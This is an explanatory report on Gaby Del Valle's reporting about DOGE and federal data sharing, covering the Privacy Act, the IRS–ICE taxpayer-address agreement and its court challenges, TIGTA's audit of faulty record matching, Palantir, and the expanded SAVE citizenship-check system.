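# Gaby Del Valle's reporting on DOGE, federal data consolidation and government AI use

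## Del Valle's work, and the rules on federal data

Gaby Del Valle is a policy reporter at The Verge, an American technology news site, where she covers privacy, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the politics of the tech industry. These subjects overlapped in 2025, when the second Trump administration began linking records that federal agencies had collected for separate purposes, which this report calls data consolidation. The administration gave much of the work to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House initiative that Elon Musk led in practice during its first months. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, agreed to let Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), DHS's arrest and deportation agency, request taxpayers' addresses. The State Department used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. Del Valle covered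 parts of this as it happened, sometimes through original reporting and often by relaying other outlets' findings.

Del Valle covered immigration and border surveillance before reporting on DOGE and federal data. In mid-2024, Del Valle's biography at The Verge still listed immigration politics, border surveillance technology and the rise of the New Right as main interests. The best-known work from that period is "The most surveilled place in America", about surveillance technology in the Arizona borderlands, which made Del Valle a finalist for the 2023 Livingston Award for National Reporting. Longreads describes its setting as the Sonoran wilderness between Yuma and Tucson, which migrants must cross to reach safety.

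In 2022 Del Valle also published "DHS Surveillance Increasingly Targets US Citizens", whose title states its argument, in The Nation, a left-wing magazine. Del Valle was therefore arguing that border tools were spreading inland, and from migrants to citizens, more than two years before DOGE existed, and the later coverage often returns to that argument. *Gaby Del Valle*, a short profile from Political Research Associates, a group that studies the American right, uses the words "reporter and critic", a fair warning that the articles contain argument as well as reporting.

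### The forms of the coverage

The features contain the most original evidence. For *The border is everywhere*, which The Verge published on 13 May 2026, Del Valle (2026) attended the Border Security Expo in Phoenix, a trade show where 193 vendors were selling equipment to DHS and the police. Del Valle personally heard Rodney Scott, the commissioner of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), tell the audience that border agents can pass what they learn in interviews to ICE "within minutes", for arrests far from the border. For the passage on Babel Street, a company whose software searches social media and maps a person's contacts, Del Valle relied on an internal CBP document obtained by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and on spending data that put DHS's payments to the company above $21 million since 2015. Del Valle also repeats Amnesty International's warning that the authorities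 had probably used Babel Street's technology against pro-Palestinian student protesters, but this is Amnesty's inference and the feature adds no proof of it.

Other reported pieces start from a lawsuit. "What happens when your phone is confiscated at the airport" (5 June 2026) draws largely on a complaint by a Minnesota labour organiser whose phone border agents had seized, and on an interview with the organiser's lawyer. CBP did not respond in time for publication, so the article gives only the organiser's side of the seizure. CBP statistics support the wider claim that device searches at the border are growing. They rose from 41,767 in fiscal year 2023 to 55,318 in 2025.

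Del Valle also writes analysis, usually drawing conclusions from facts that others have gathered. "Trump's mass deportations are only possible with racial profiling" (29 May 2026) rests on court records collected by The City, a nonprofit newsroom in New York. The City counted 430 street arrests in the New York area between October 2025 and mid-March 2026 and found that 93% involved Latinos, who make up 66% of the area's undocumented population. The disparity is striking, but data from New York alone does not establish the "only" in the headline, which is a claim about the whole country.

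Short posts make up much of the 2025 material. On 6 March 2025 Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) broke the news of "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme of AI-assisted reviews of student visa holders' accounts. The Verge's *Marco Rubio will use AI to revoke student visas of pro-Palestine protesters* is Del Valle's two-paragraph version. It credits Axios and adds that Rubio, the secretary of state, had been calling for such revocations since October 2023. Its headline describes the targets as "pro-Palestine protesters", whereas the officials in the Axios report spoke of foreigners who appear to support Hamas or other designated terror groups. Critics of the programme would say that this means pro-Palestine protesters in practice, but the officials did not say so. A post of this kind is evidence of what another outlet reported and when, but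 readers have to go back to that outlet to judge whether the report is true.

Del Valle's *DOGE staffer ‘Big Balls’ has access to immigration agency’s data* is longer, but it again relies on a document that another outlet obtained. FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, had obtained a memo of 28 March 2025 about four DOGE staffers' access to the "data lake" of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency for legal immigration. A data lake is a central store of data from many systems, and one of FedScoop's sources said that this one included records on refugees and asylum seekers. Del Valle added context about Musk's views on immigration and said that the memo contained no explanation of why DOGE needed the access.

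Two more posts follow the same pattern. Del Valle's "Mass deportation? There's an app for that" took its facts from a CBP press release about CBP Home, an app immigrants can use to tell the government they plan to leave, and added Del Valle's own judgement, calling it "a clear attempt to intimidate people into leaving the country". Del Valle's "Some Palantir employees are worried about 'reputational damage'", also in The Verge, relayed New York Times reporting about unease inside Palantir, whose software lets government clients join and search separate databases.

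The pieces that bear most closely on agency data and government technology are these:

| Date | Piece | Form | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | *Marco Rubio will use AI to revoke student visas* | Short post | Axios |
| March 2025 | *Mass deportation? There's an app for that* | Short post | CBP press release |
| Spring 2025, after the memo of 28 March | *DOGE staffer ‘Big Balls’ has access* | News article | FedScoop |
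| About June 2025 | *Some Palantir employees are worried* | Short post | The New York Times |
| 13 May 2026 | *The border is everywhere* | Reported feature | Del Valle's reporting, CBP document, spending data |
| 5 June 2026 | *What happens when your phone is confiscated* | Reported article | Court complaint, interview, CBP statistics |

By early summer 2026, Del Valle had moved on to other subjects. Of the ten articles she published between 13 May and 11 June, several are about wiretapping law or legal immigration, and none is about DOGE or tax records.

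### Why agencies kept records apart

The United States has never had one official file on each resident, partly by choice. In the mid-1960s federal officials considered a national data centre that would pool records from several agencies, but opposition in Congress killed the plan. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a set of principles for computerised records. One was that people should be able to prevent information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Congress built the Privacy Act of 1974 around that idea. Watergate had forced Richard Nixon from office that year, and his attempts to use tax files against opponents were still fresh in memory.

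There were also practical reasons to keep federal databases separate. The Migration Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, describes the walls between them as "erected for operational and privacy reasons". Each agency built systems for its own job. Separation limits how much data one intruder or curious employee can reach. People also answer more honestly when they trust an agency not to share their answers, which matters a great deal to a tax agency that wants undocumented workers to declare their income.

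The Privacy Act's basic rule is short. An agency may not disclose a record about an individual to any person, or to another agency, without that individual's written consent. The rule covers records in a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by name, number or some other personal identifier. A dozen exceptions follow, and two of them do most of the work in the disputes over DOGE:

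- Officers and employees of the agency that keeps the record may see it if they need it to perform their duties.
- The agency may disclose a record for a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must have published that use in advance.

The agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, describing whom the system covers, what it contains and each routine use. To add a use, the agency must give the public at least 30 days to comment. An agency can therefore add to its own permitted uses, but it must do so publicly, and there are limits to what counts as "compatible". In 1988 Congress added a requirement for computer matching, the automated comparison of two sets of records to check eligibility for benefits or recover debts. The two agencies must first sign a written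 agreement that states the purpose and the legal authority.

Whether an agency can lawfully share personal data can depend on the purpose. Suppose Ana Reyes, a green-card holder in Ohio, receives disability benefits, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) has Reyes's address, bank details and diagnosis. The SSA sends the address to the Treasury so it can pay the benefit. This disclosure is lawful because the SSA's published notice lists payment as a routine use, and payment is clearly compatible with the reason Reyes gave the address. Months later, another Treasury official asks for the address to build a list of households for a project that no notice mentions. Without Reyes's consent or some other exception, the SSA would break the law by sending it, even though the data and the receiving department are the same.

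Suppose instead that ICE wants the address. The Act has an exception for law enforcement, but the head of the requesting agency must ask in writing and specify both the portion of the record and the enforcement activity. That suits a request about one person better than a request about a million. (Tax records have stricter protection still, under Section 6103 of the tax code.)

The exception for an agency's own staff applies only to people who work for the agency and need the particular record. Fortune (2025) reported from sworn court statements that the ten DOGE staffers at the SSA in March 2025 were four special government employees and six people on loan from other departments. The government and its challengers disagree about whose employees they were under the Act, and about whether a search for fraud creates a need to see everyone's record or only the suspicious ones.

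The Privacy Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents. In the USCIS data lake that Del Valle wrote about, it covers the files of naturalised citizens but not those of people with Temporary Protected Status, which temporarily shields them from deportation.

### The two executive orders

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order renamed the US Digital Service, an existing White House technology unit, as the US DOGE Service, and set up a temporary organisation within it that would end on 4 July 2026. Each agency head had to form a DOGE team of at least four people and give the service "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems, to the maximum extent consistent with law.

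The second order, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos", issued on 20 March 2025, extended the demand for access to cover any federal official whom the president or an agency head designated. FlowingData's *Ignoring citizens privacy to build a centralized database and track people* (2025) reproduces a passage by Makena Kelly and Vittoria Elliott of Wired, who highlighted the requirement that agencies facilitate the "sharing and consolidation of unclassified agency records", both internally and with one another. Experts they consulted said that agencies had previously shared data often, but had documented the sharing and limited it to specific purposes. The March order also required agency heads to rescind guidance that hindered sharing and to review their Privacy Act notices.

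Officials had previously needed a reason to share a record. The two orders made sharing the default, so officials now needed a reason to refuse. Neither order could change the Privacy Act, since a president cannot amend a statute.

The government's main justification was fraud, a concern with real evidence behind it. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, estimated that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Auditors had also complained for years that the Treasury could not reliably stop payments to dead people because it lacked full access to the SSA's death records. Congress eventually granted that access by statute, for a trial period and a stated purpose, roughly as the older system was supposed to work. Musk's figures were much looser. Fortune reported that he had suggested fraud in entitlement programmes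 alone might reach $700 billion a year, well above the top of the auditors' range for the whole government.

The other stated aim was modernisation. In the first order, the White House promised to modernise technology and raise productivity, according to Longreads' *DOGE Pilled* (2025), which introduces a profile of one of DOGE's young engineers. Kelly and Elliott quoted an official who argued that the government would have to bring its data together before it could use AI tools at scale.

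### Lawsuits, and the end of DOGE

Lawsuits began almost at once. The Privacy Act lets people sue for damages after a wilful violation, but it does not authorize courts to block a disclosure. Challengers have therefore relied heavily on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. Most of the rulings so far have been provisional.

A preliminary injunction halts a practice while the lawsuit about it continues. To get one, the challengers must show that they will probably win and that waiting would do them harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also weighs the burden on the other side and the public interest. On 21 November 2025, a federal judge blocked the IRS from sharing further records with ICE and wrote that the agreement between the agencies was likely unlawful, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *ICE and IRS reach agreement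 to share taxpayer information* (2025). That finding is a prediction of the outcome, and a higher court may disagree with it.

A stay suspends another court's order or an agency's action, usually during an appeal or a lawsuit. The government won an important one on 6 June 2025, when the Supreme Court suspended a lower court's injunction and let DOGE use Social Security systems, PBS reported. The stay did not settle whether that access was legal.

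The litigation outlasted DOGE. Musk left at the end of May 2025. On 23 November, Reuters reported that Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office, had said that DOGE "doesn't exist". The next day's Fortune newsletter was headlined *DOGE is…dead?* (Nusca, 2025). The doubt was reasonable, because Kupor also insisted that DOGE's principles were alive and well without a central leadership, and several of its staff had already moved to other government jobs. DOGE's closing post came in July 2026, the month the temporary organisation was due to end under its founding order.

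## The IRS–ICE agreement on taxpayers' addresses

The evidence on this case comes from court rulings, a government audit and other reporters, because none of the Del Valle pieces listed above is about tax records. The case still fits her wider subject of immigration enforcement far from the border. ICE wanted the IRS's files because they contain recent home addresses, and its own addresses were often out of date. One federal agent told ProPublica that some leads seemed to date "from two administrations ago". On 8 April 2025, Axios' *IRS agrees to share immigrants' data with ICE* (2025) reported, citing a court filing, that the two agencies had reached a deal.

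### Why undocumented immigrants file taxes

US law taxes anyone who earns income in the country, whatever their immigration status. People who cannot get a Social Security number file with an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the IRS issues. Some ITIN holders are in the country legally or live abroad, so having an ITIN does not by itself show that a person is undocumented. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that about 3.8 million returns for 2022 included at least one ITIN. Those returns showed about $14.4 billion in income tax and $6.5 billion in Social Security and Medicare taxes.

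Many filers also hope a tax record will help them later. Green card applicants often have to show "good moral character" and physical presence in the United States, and years of returns are evidence of both.

The IRS encouraged them by promising confidentiality. In its 1995 notice proposing the ITIN, it wrote that the numbers "are intended for tax use only" and that Section 6103 of the tax code strictly barred it from giving the information to other agencies. Judge Indira Talwani (2026) relied on that notice in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent*, one of the rulings described below. The IRS had overstated the protection, because Section 6103 already had exceptions for criminal investigations. But it kept repeating the message, and in 2017 it told the Washington Post that it had no authorization to share tax data with ICE.

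Critics of the agreement argue that breaking this promise will cost the Treasury money because people who fear arrest will stop filing tax returns. Experts made that prediction to Fortune (2025) before the agencies signed the agreement, and the magazine put undocumented immigrants' federal and state taxes at $97 billion in 2022. Only part of that revenue is at risk, since employers withhold payroll taxes and shops collect sales taxes even if people don't file returns.

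Most of the evidence that people have stopped filing is testimony. The Community Economic Development Center, which helps immigrants in New Bedford, Massachusetts, with their taxes, told Talwani's court that its attendance had fallen. It also said that it could not lawfully advise members to skip filing but could no longer assure them that filing was safe.

### Section 6103 and its criminal exception

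Congress rewrote Section 6103 in 1976, after Watergate, and made confidentiality the default. The protection covers tax returns and "return information", a broad category that includes a taxpayer's name, mailing address and identification number. Unlike the Privacy Act, it applies regardless of the taxpayer's immigration status. An agency that lawfully receives tax data must also keep it confidential.

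Federal agencies investigating crimes unrelated to tax can get around the default in several ways. Talwani's ruling sets out the three that bear on this case:

| What investigators want | Who approves it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information the taxpayer filed, under 6103(i)(1) | A federal judge | Reasonable cause to believe that someone committed a specific crime and that the record is relevant; no other reasonable source |
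| Information the IRS created or got from someone else, under 6103(i)(2) | The IRS, after a written request from the head of the agency | The request gives the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the criminal statute and a specific reason |
| A fugitive's location, under 6103(i)(5) | A federal judge | A federal felony arrest warrant already exists |

ICE relied on section 6103(i)(2), which does not require a judge's approval. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal case may receive the information, and they may use it only for that case.

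In 1982, Congress added a sentence to 6103(i)(2) under which a taxpayer's "identity", which includes the address, does not count as information from the taxpayer for the purposes of that provision. Without that sentence, an address would usually seem to fall under the first row and require a judge's approval, because the IRS usually gets it from the taxpayer's return. The government reads the sentence literally, so the IRS can send the address in response to a valid request, even if the requesting agency wants nothing else.

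Opponents say that Congress meant the sentence only to let the IRS attach a name and address to other material, not to hand over an address alone. Fred Fielding, the White House counsel in 1982, explained in a memo that the IRS could not in practice send investigators a third party's information about a person without also naming the person. Opponents can also point to the rule for fugitives, since Congress would hardly have required a warrant and a judge's order to locate a wanted felon if a letter from an agency head were enough.

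The IRS used to refuse requests for addresses alone because, according to its staff manual, a requester has to supply an address and so should not need one. The agency deleted that instruction on 17 April 2025, ten days after the agreement. The old reasoning is weaker than it sounds, since an investigator may well have a person's address from 2015 and want the current one. Still, the requirement to supply an address turned out to be the most important part of the provision.

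### What the agreement requires

In February 2025 ICE asked the IRS to help it locate about 700,000 people with final orders to leave the country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem signed the memorandum of understanding on 7 April. Melanie Krause, the acting IRS commissioner, resigned over the deal, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

Being in the country without permission is generally a civil matter, and 6103(i)(2) covers only crimes. The agreement therefore centres on a criminal statute that punishes people who wilfully fail to leave within 90 days of a final removal order, though ICE may name other criminal statutes. For each person, ICE must submit:

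- the person's name and address;
- the tax period that the request concerns;
- the criminal statute under which ICE is investigating;
- the date and case number of the removal order;
- the reason why the address is relevant to the investigation;
- the names of the ICE officers personally and directly engaged in it.

ICE must also attest that its officers will use the address only for criminal proceedings or investigations that may lead to them. The IRS then checks the request and returns it if it is incomplete or invalid. Otherwise, the IRS searches its records for the person's last known address and sends ICE either that address or a notice that it could not identify the person. The IRS has said that it sent ICE addresses and no other tax information.

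Some observers expected a stricter check. The American Immigration Council, which advocates for immigrants, wrote in 2025 that the IRS would compare ICE's address for a taxpayer with its own records and release information only if the two matched. Such a check would have confirmed addresses ICE already had and given it few new ones.

DHS defended the sharing as ordinary law enforcement. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it said it planned to use the tax information to enforce "long-neglected criminal laws that apply to illegal aliens". DHS also told KVIA, a television station in El Paso, that the government was "finally doing what it should have all along" by sharing information. In court the government went further and said that the IRS must answer any valid DHS request about someone under criminal investigation.

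### Three requests in June 2025

ICE's first request under the agreement, on 5 June 2025, covered what it called "the full alien population", 7,615,279 people. The request named no tax period and cited the crime of improper entry for everyone. ICE said its main goal was to add the most recent addresses to its data. The IRS rejected the request two days later. On 24 June ICE tried again with about 7.3 million records, and IRS staff found four required elements missing, including the reason for the request and the names of the investigating officers. ProPublica reported that the acting general counsel of the IRS refused to hand over millions of records and that officials then forced the lawyer out.

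These early refusals count in the agreement's favour because they show that IRS staff applied its terms. They also make it hard to believe that ICE started with a list of criminal suspects, since no agency has seven million individual investigations under way.

On 27 June ICE sent a third request, for about 1.28 million people, and this time the IRS accepted it. The IRS screened out people who had not overstayed a removal order by 90 days. On 7 August it gave ICE 47,289 last known addresses, about 3.7% of the number requested. ICE compared them with its own list and found that roughly 33,000 of them, about 70%, were updated addresses.

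### How the matching went wrong

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, examined how the agency had chosen those 47,289 records. TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (4 June 2026) found that the matching criteria could not identify records accurately and consistently.

The IRS had automated the process because of the volume. A first filter checked that ICE's address field was not blank and contained a five- or nine-digit number. It did not check whether that number was a real ZIP code, so a five-digit house number or 00000 could pass. TIGTA's examples of entries that passed include "failed to provide" and "refused to provide U.S. address", each followed by a made-up code.

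If ICE had supplied a taxpayer number, the IRS compared the name and number with its records and, when both matched, sent the last known address without checking ICE's address again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), this method produced 42,695 of the disclosures, or 90.3%. If ICE had supplied no number, the IRS required the name and address to match so exactly that "AVE" failed to match "AVE." with a full stop. The first check was therefore too loose, since the law requires an address, while the second was too strict and probably missed many people whom ICE had identified correctly.

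The loose check matters because comparing addresses can reveal a mistaken identity. Suppose a clerk mixes up two files, and ICE's record for one Daniel Kim ends up with the Social Security number of another, a US citizen in a different state. The name and number match, so the IRS sends ICE the citizen's home address. If the IRS had compared ICE's address with those on the citizen's tax account, it would probably have noticed the error. The risk is greater where many people share a name, and the plaintiffs in Massachusetts pointed out that almost a quarter of Korean Americans have the surname Kim.

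TIGTA did not report any case of this kind or try to count the errors. Jacob Bogage wrote in *Who could have seen this coming?* that the IRS had shared data on "thousands of the wrong taxpayers". He had sources inside the government and broke the story of the faulty disclosures with Jeff Stein and Perry Stein. The official record supports a narrower claim, that the IRS answered thousands of requests that lacked a usable address, and those people may well have been the ones ICE was looking for.

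TIGTA raised its concerns with the IRS in November and December 2025. The IRS checked the data by hand, confirmed the problem and notified DHS on 23 January 2026. On 11 February it told the courts in a sworn declaration by its chief risk and control officer, Dottie Romo. Romo estimated that ICE had supplied incomplete or insufficient addresses for less than 5% of the 47,289, or fewer than about 2,365 people. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly wrote that the IRS had probably violated Section 6103 about 42,695 times, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Implementation Questioned by Appeals Court*. Her figure is higher because she counted every disclosure in which the IRS had matched a taxpayer number and skipped the address comparison, while Romo counted only visibly bad addresses.

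TIGTA also found weaknesses in how ICE protected tax data. The IRS had reviewed ICE's safeguards in November 2023, and some of the problems it found were still unresolved when ICE received the addresses. ICE missed three deadlines for a plan to fix them, then submitted one in July 2025 without completion dates. By May 2026, it had not sent the update due in January. TIGTA made no recommendations about the matching because the lawsuits were pending and the IRS said it had shared nothing more.

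### Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent

The government won the first case. Immigrants' rights groups sued in Washington in March 2025, before the agencies had signed the agreement, and later asked the court to block it. On 12 May a district judge refused, concluding that the agreement did not violate the tax code. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision on 24 February 2026.

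The appeals court gave two reasons. It held that the agreement only clarified duties that the law already imposed, so it was not a "final agency action" that courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act. It also said the statutory text was "crystal clear" that addresses are not taxpayer return information for the purposes of 6103(i)(2), so the IRS can disclose them in response to a valid request. The plaintiffs had argued that Congress never intended mass requests for addresses alone. The judges refused to add limits missing from the text and gave little weight to the IRS's old interpretation.

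The government won this substantial victory without a friendly panel. Senior Judge Harry Edwards, a Carter appointee, wrote the opinion, and two Obama appointees joined it. But the court considered only the agreement as written. It knew about Romo's declaration but said that how the IRS had actually shared the data was not before it. As of mid-September 2026, the Congressional Research Service had described no later ruling in the case.

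### Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS

A taxpayer advocacy group, a small-business group and two unions filed the second lawsuit in February 2025 to challenge DOGE's access to tax systems. That August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service*, they challenged the IRS's handling of ICE's request for addresses. On 21 November, Kollar-Kotelly suspended the address-sharing policy and issued a preliminary injunction. The IRS may now give DHS tax information under 6103(i)(2) only "in strict compliance" with that provision.

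Kollar-Kotelly found several probable violations. The IRS had not confirmed that ICE's address matched one in its own records. ICE had given no specific reason for wanting each person's address and no proper tax period. It had also named a single official to receive the whole list, and nobody can be personally engaged in more than a million investigations. The government answered that an investigation may start "with a high-level view of agency data", but the judge held that passing information along to others is not enough. She also faulted the IRS for reversing a long-standing policy without explaining why.

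The government appealed in January 2026, arguing that the injunction hindered law enforcement. Romo's declaration then weakened its position. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*, a Justice Department lawyer agreed at the May hearing that the way the IRS had carried out the sharing did not comply with Section 6103, but maintained that this was an error and not the policy. Judge Patricia Millett, who had joined the pro-government ruling in February, told him that the declaration was "exhibit A" of the policy.

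On 8 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the injunction. To reconcile this with its February decision, the court distinguished the agreement from the matching procedure. The agreement restated the law, but the procedure departed from the agreement's terms, which made it a new policy that courts could review. The judges found that the procedure probably broke the law in at least two ways, by not requiring a real address and by not restricting the data to officials working on each case. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the complaint about law enforcement was "a gripe with Congress, not the court" (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). Raymond's headline presents the illegality as settled, but the ruling is about what the plaintiffs will probably prove.

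FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the court's warning that the IRS was now "on notice twice over" and that officials who wilfully disclose tax information face civil and criminal penalties. The injunction remains in force while the case continues, but the IRS can still answer a lawful request about a named suspect.

### The Massachusetts case

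The Washington injunction binds the IRS, but ICE already had the addresses. Four community organisations, including the one in New Bedford, sued in Massachusetts in September 2025 and also named ICE and DHS as defendants. In January 2026 Talwani declined to issue a second order against the IRS. She also declined to restrain the SSA, because the record did not show that it was sharing tax data with ICE or was likely to do so. On 5 February she barred ICE and DHS from viewing, copying or using the addresses.

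Talwani relied on ICE's own sworn statements. The IRS had sent the data to a technology unit, which compared it with ICE's list and passed it to an analysis team. Neither unit conducts the criminal investigations. At the time of the statement, the file was on the computer of one technical employee or contractor, and ICE had not yet loaded it into its main databases. Talwani also noted that the same officers decide whether to recommend criminal prosecution or only detain and deport someone, which is a civil process. She could not see how they would use an address for a prosecution but forget it when deporting people. She also found no evidence that specific criminal investigations existed. According to Brookings, ICE has said that it did not use the data to deport anyone.

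Talwani treated the agreement itself as reviewable, but less than three weeks later the D.C. Circuit held that it was not. The government's appeal is before the First Circuit in Boston, which does not have to follow either view. In its June brief, the Justice Department argued that Talwani should never have granted the injunction and that the injunction was obstructing criminal enforcement (Sikes, 2026, *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE*).

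At the latest reported step, the hearing on 7 October 2026, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it seek almost anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. If the government wins in the First Circuit, ICE could regain some use of the 47,289 addresses, but only within limits that Kollar-Kotelly told the Treasury to impose. The IRS still could not send more addresses by the same method.

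## DOGE, Palantir and the pooling of agency records

The IRS sent ICE a limited set of addresses under a written agreement. Many of DOGE's critics feared something much larger, a single system that would let officials look up almost anyone in the country. Del Valle relayed that fear in *Some Palantir employees are worried about ‘reputational damage’ over the company’s work*, a two-paragraph post on The Verge, writing that the spread of Palantir's software "may help Trump achieve his goal of creating a master database". Palantir had received more than $113 million in federal funds since Trump took office, Del Valle wrote, and was reportedly discussing contracts with the SSA and the IRS.

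The post links to its source, "Trump Taps Palantir to Compile Data on Americans", a New York Times article by Sheera Frenkel and Aaron Krolik published on 30 May 2025. The post therefore dates from that day or soon after. Del Valle had already covered DOGE's access to agency records in the article on the USCIS data lake.

The $113 million is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that Palantir is a large contractor, which was not in dispute. The figure includes extra money on existing contracts and work for the Pentagon, and Palantir took in more than $1 billion from US government customers in 2024.

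The remark about reputational damage came from Linda Xia, a former engineer, who told the Times that combining so much data raised the risk of misuse "even with the noblest of intentions". Other, unnamed employees worried about gathering sensitive records in one place and thought some DOGE staff were careless about security. Xia had also signed a letter from 13 former employees, which appeared a few weeks earlier in NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company’s work with Trump administration* (2025). The signatories argued that the company had abandoned its code of conduct, which they had understood as a promise to protect the vulnerable.

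The unease later spread among current staff. It reached a crisis point in January 2026, after federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, during protests against ICE in Minneapolis, according to Wired's *Palantir Employees Are Starting to Wonder if They’re the Bad Guys*. One employee told the magazine that people were not afraid to challenge Alex Karp, the chief executive, but doubted that doing so would change anything.

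### Three meanings of "master database"

Musk made the case for joining records in a Fox News interview in February 2025. The biggest opening for fraud, he said, was that "these databases don't talk to each other" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Judge: Federal government lawyers ‘barely defend’ giving Elon Musk’s DOGE illegal access*). Databases can be made to talk in several ways, though, and people have used "master database" for at least three:

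- **A merged copy.** Officials load records from several agencies into one store.
- **A query layer.** The records stay where they are, and software searches them together.
- **Repeated exchange.** Agencies send each other files or answers on request.

The person in the records may not notice any difference between a merged copy, a query layer and repeated exchange, but the risks differ. An intruder who breaks into a merged copy gets everything at once, while the safety of a query layer depends on its permissions. Repeated exchange leaves requests and replies that an auditor can check, which is how TIGTA found the faulty address matches.

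The evidence for a merged copy is the weakest. In April 2025 Makena Kelly and Vittoria Elliott reported in Wired that DOGE was building a DHS database to track immigrants, by adding SSA, IRS and voter records to the USCIS data lake. Their account of the uploads relied on unnamed sources. The memo FedScoop obtained confirms that DOGE staff could access the data lake, but not that they added other agencies' records to it. Nothing the government has admitted in the lawsuits described below settles whether they did.

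There is better evidence of a query layer, at least for immigration enforcement. ICE agreed in spring 2025 to pay Palantir $30 million for "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements, NPR reported. Palantir explained the work to its own staff on an internal wiki page, which 404 Media, a technology news site, obtained and published in *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*. The page concerns a system for finding people to deport. It is good evidence that Palantir was building such a tool, but the "master database" in the headline is 404 Media's phrase. (A later section covers the software that scores addresses for ICE.)

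The evidence about Palantir's role at the IRS is mixed. The agency has a publicly documented business relationship with Palantir, whose software it bought for its criminal investigators years before DOGE existed. Wired reported in April 2025, again citing unnamed sources, that DOGE wanted to build a "mega API" and that Palantir was involved. The mega API would be a single interface through which approved software could read data from all the IRS's systems.

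Palantir called the Times article "blatantly untrue". It says that it processes data for its customers, who decide what happens to that data. This is a fair answer to the idea that Palantir itself keeps a file on every American, but it doesn't answer the concern in Del Valle's post about what government officials could do with the software.

### SAVE, the best-documented case

Repeated exchange is the best documented of the three, because the government has described one such system, Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), in detail in court. SAVE is a DHS service that Congress created in 1986 so benefit offices could check applicants' immigration status. For almost four decades it mainly searched DHS's own files, usually for one person at a time. It generally could not confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, because DHS had no immigration records on them.

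In March 2025 Trump ordered DHS to help election officials check voters' citizenship, and DHS then connected SAVE to the SSA. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains how the new version works:

1. A state or local office submits names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers, for one person or for a long list.
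2. DHS sends the details to the SSA, which compares them with its records.
3. The SSA reports whether each item matches and whether its records show the person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead.
4. DHS passes on the results. If SAVE cannot confirm citizenship, it may tell the office to contact the person, who may then have to prove it.

If the office supplies only part of a Social Security number and the SSA finds a match, the SSA also gives DHS all nine digits for DHS's own records. Enough of these exchanges could slowly build a merged collection of records, even if nobody ever copied a whole database.

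The SSA's citizenship data can also be out of date, since someone who got a Social Security number as an immigrant and later naturalised may still appear as a non-citizen. In Travis County, Texas, 25% of the possible non-citizens SAVE identified had already proved their citizenship, according to an investigation described in Truthdig's *Judge: SAVE Act ‘Trampled’ Voter Privacy*. The government did not contest that finding. At least three citizens temporarily lost their voter registration.

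The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and several citizens sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan at first refused to block the system because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. On 22 June 2026, after full argument, she ruled for them. She held that the agencies had no statutory authority for the overhaul and had violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, as NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026) reported. Her order in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) set aside DHS's Privacy Act notice for the new system.

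On 4 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend her ruling, partly for the procedural reason that the government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing. Later that month the Supreme Court sided with the government by six votes to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. DHS can therefore use the expanded SAVE while the appeal continues. In a separate case that month, Judge James Boasberg declined several states' request to block DHS's access to welfare data (Moore, 2026, *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access to Welfare Data*).

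### What happened at the Social Security Administration

The SSA is the most revealing case because the government changed its account of it. Acting commissioner Michelle King left in February 2025 after refusing to give DOGE access to the agency's database, according to Brookings' *DOGE is disrupting Social Security*. The White House replaced her with Leland Dudek, whom the agency had been investigating for sharing sensitive data with DOGE.

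Some of the waste DOGE was looking for was real. Fortune reported that the SSA estimated it made almost $72 billion in improper payments from 2015 through 2022. That was less than 1% of benefits, and improper payments include honest mistakes.

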